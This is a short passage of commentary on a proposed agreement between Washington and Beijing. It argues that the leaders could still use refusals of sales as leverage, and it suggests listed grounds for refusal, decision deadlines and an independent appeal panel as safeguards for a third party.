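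This is a good answer to the charge that the rules serve only the leaders, but even with a presumption of approval, the leaders could still refuse a sale. They could use that threat to win concessions on trade or defense. The agreement could reduce this risk by listing the only grounds for refusing a party, setting a deadline for each decision and letting the buyer appeal to a panel that neither Washington nor Beijing controls. Both might resist these limits, but without them C would have a defensible reason to stay out.
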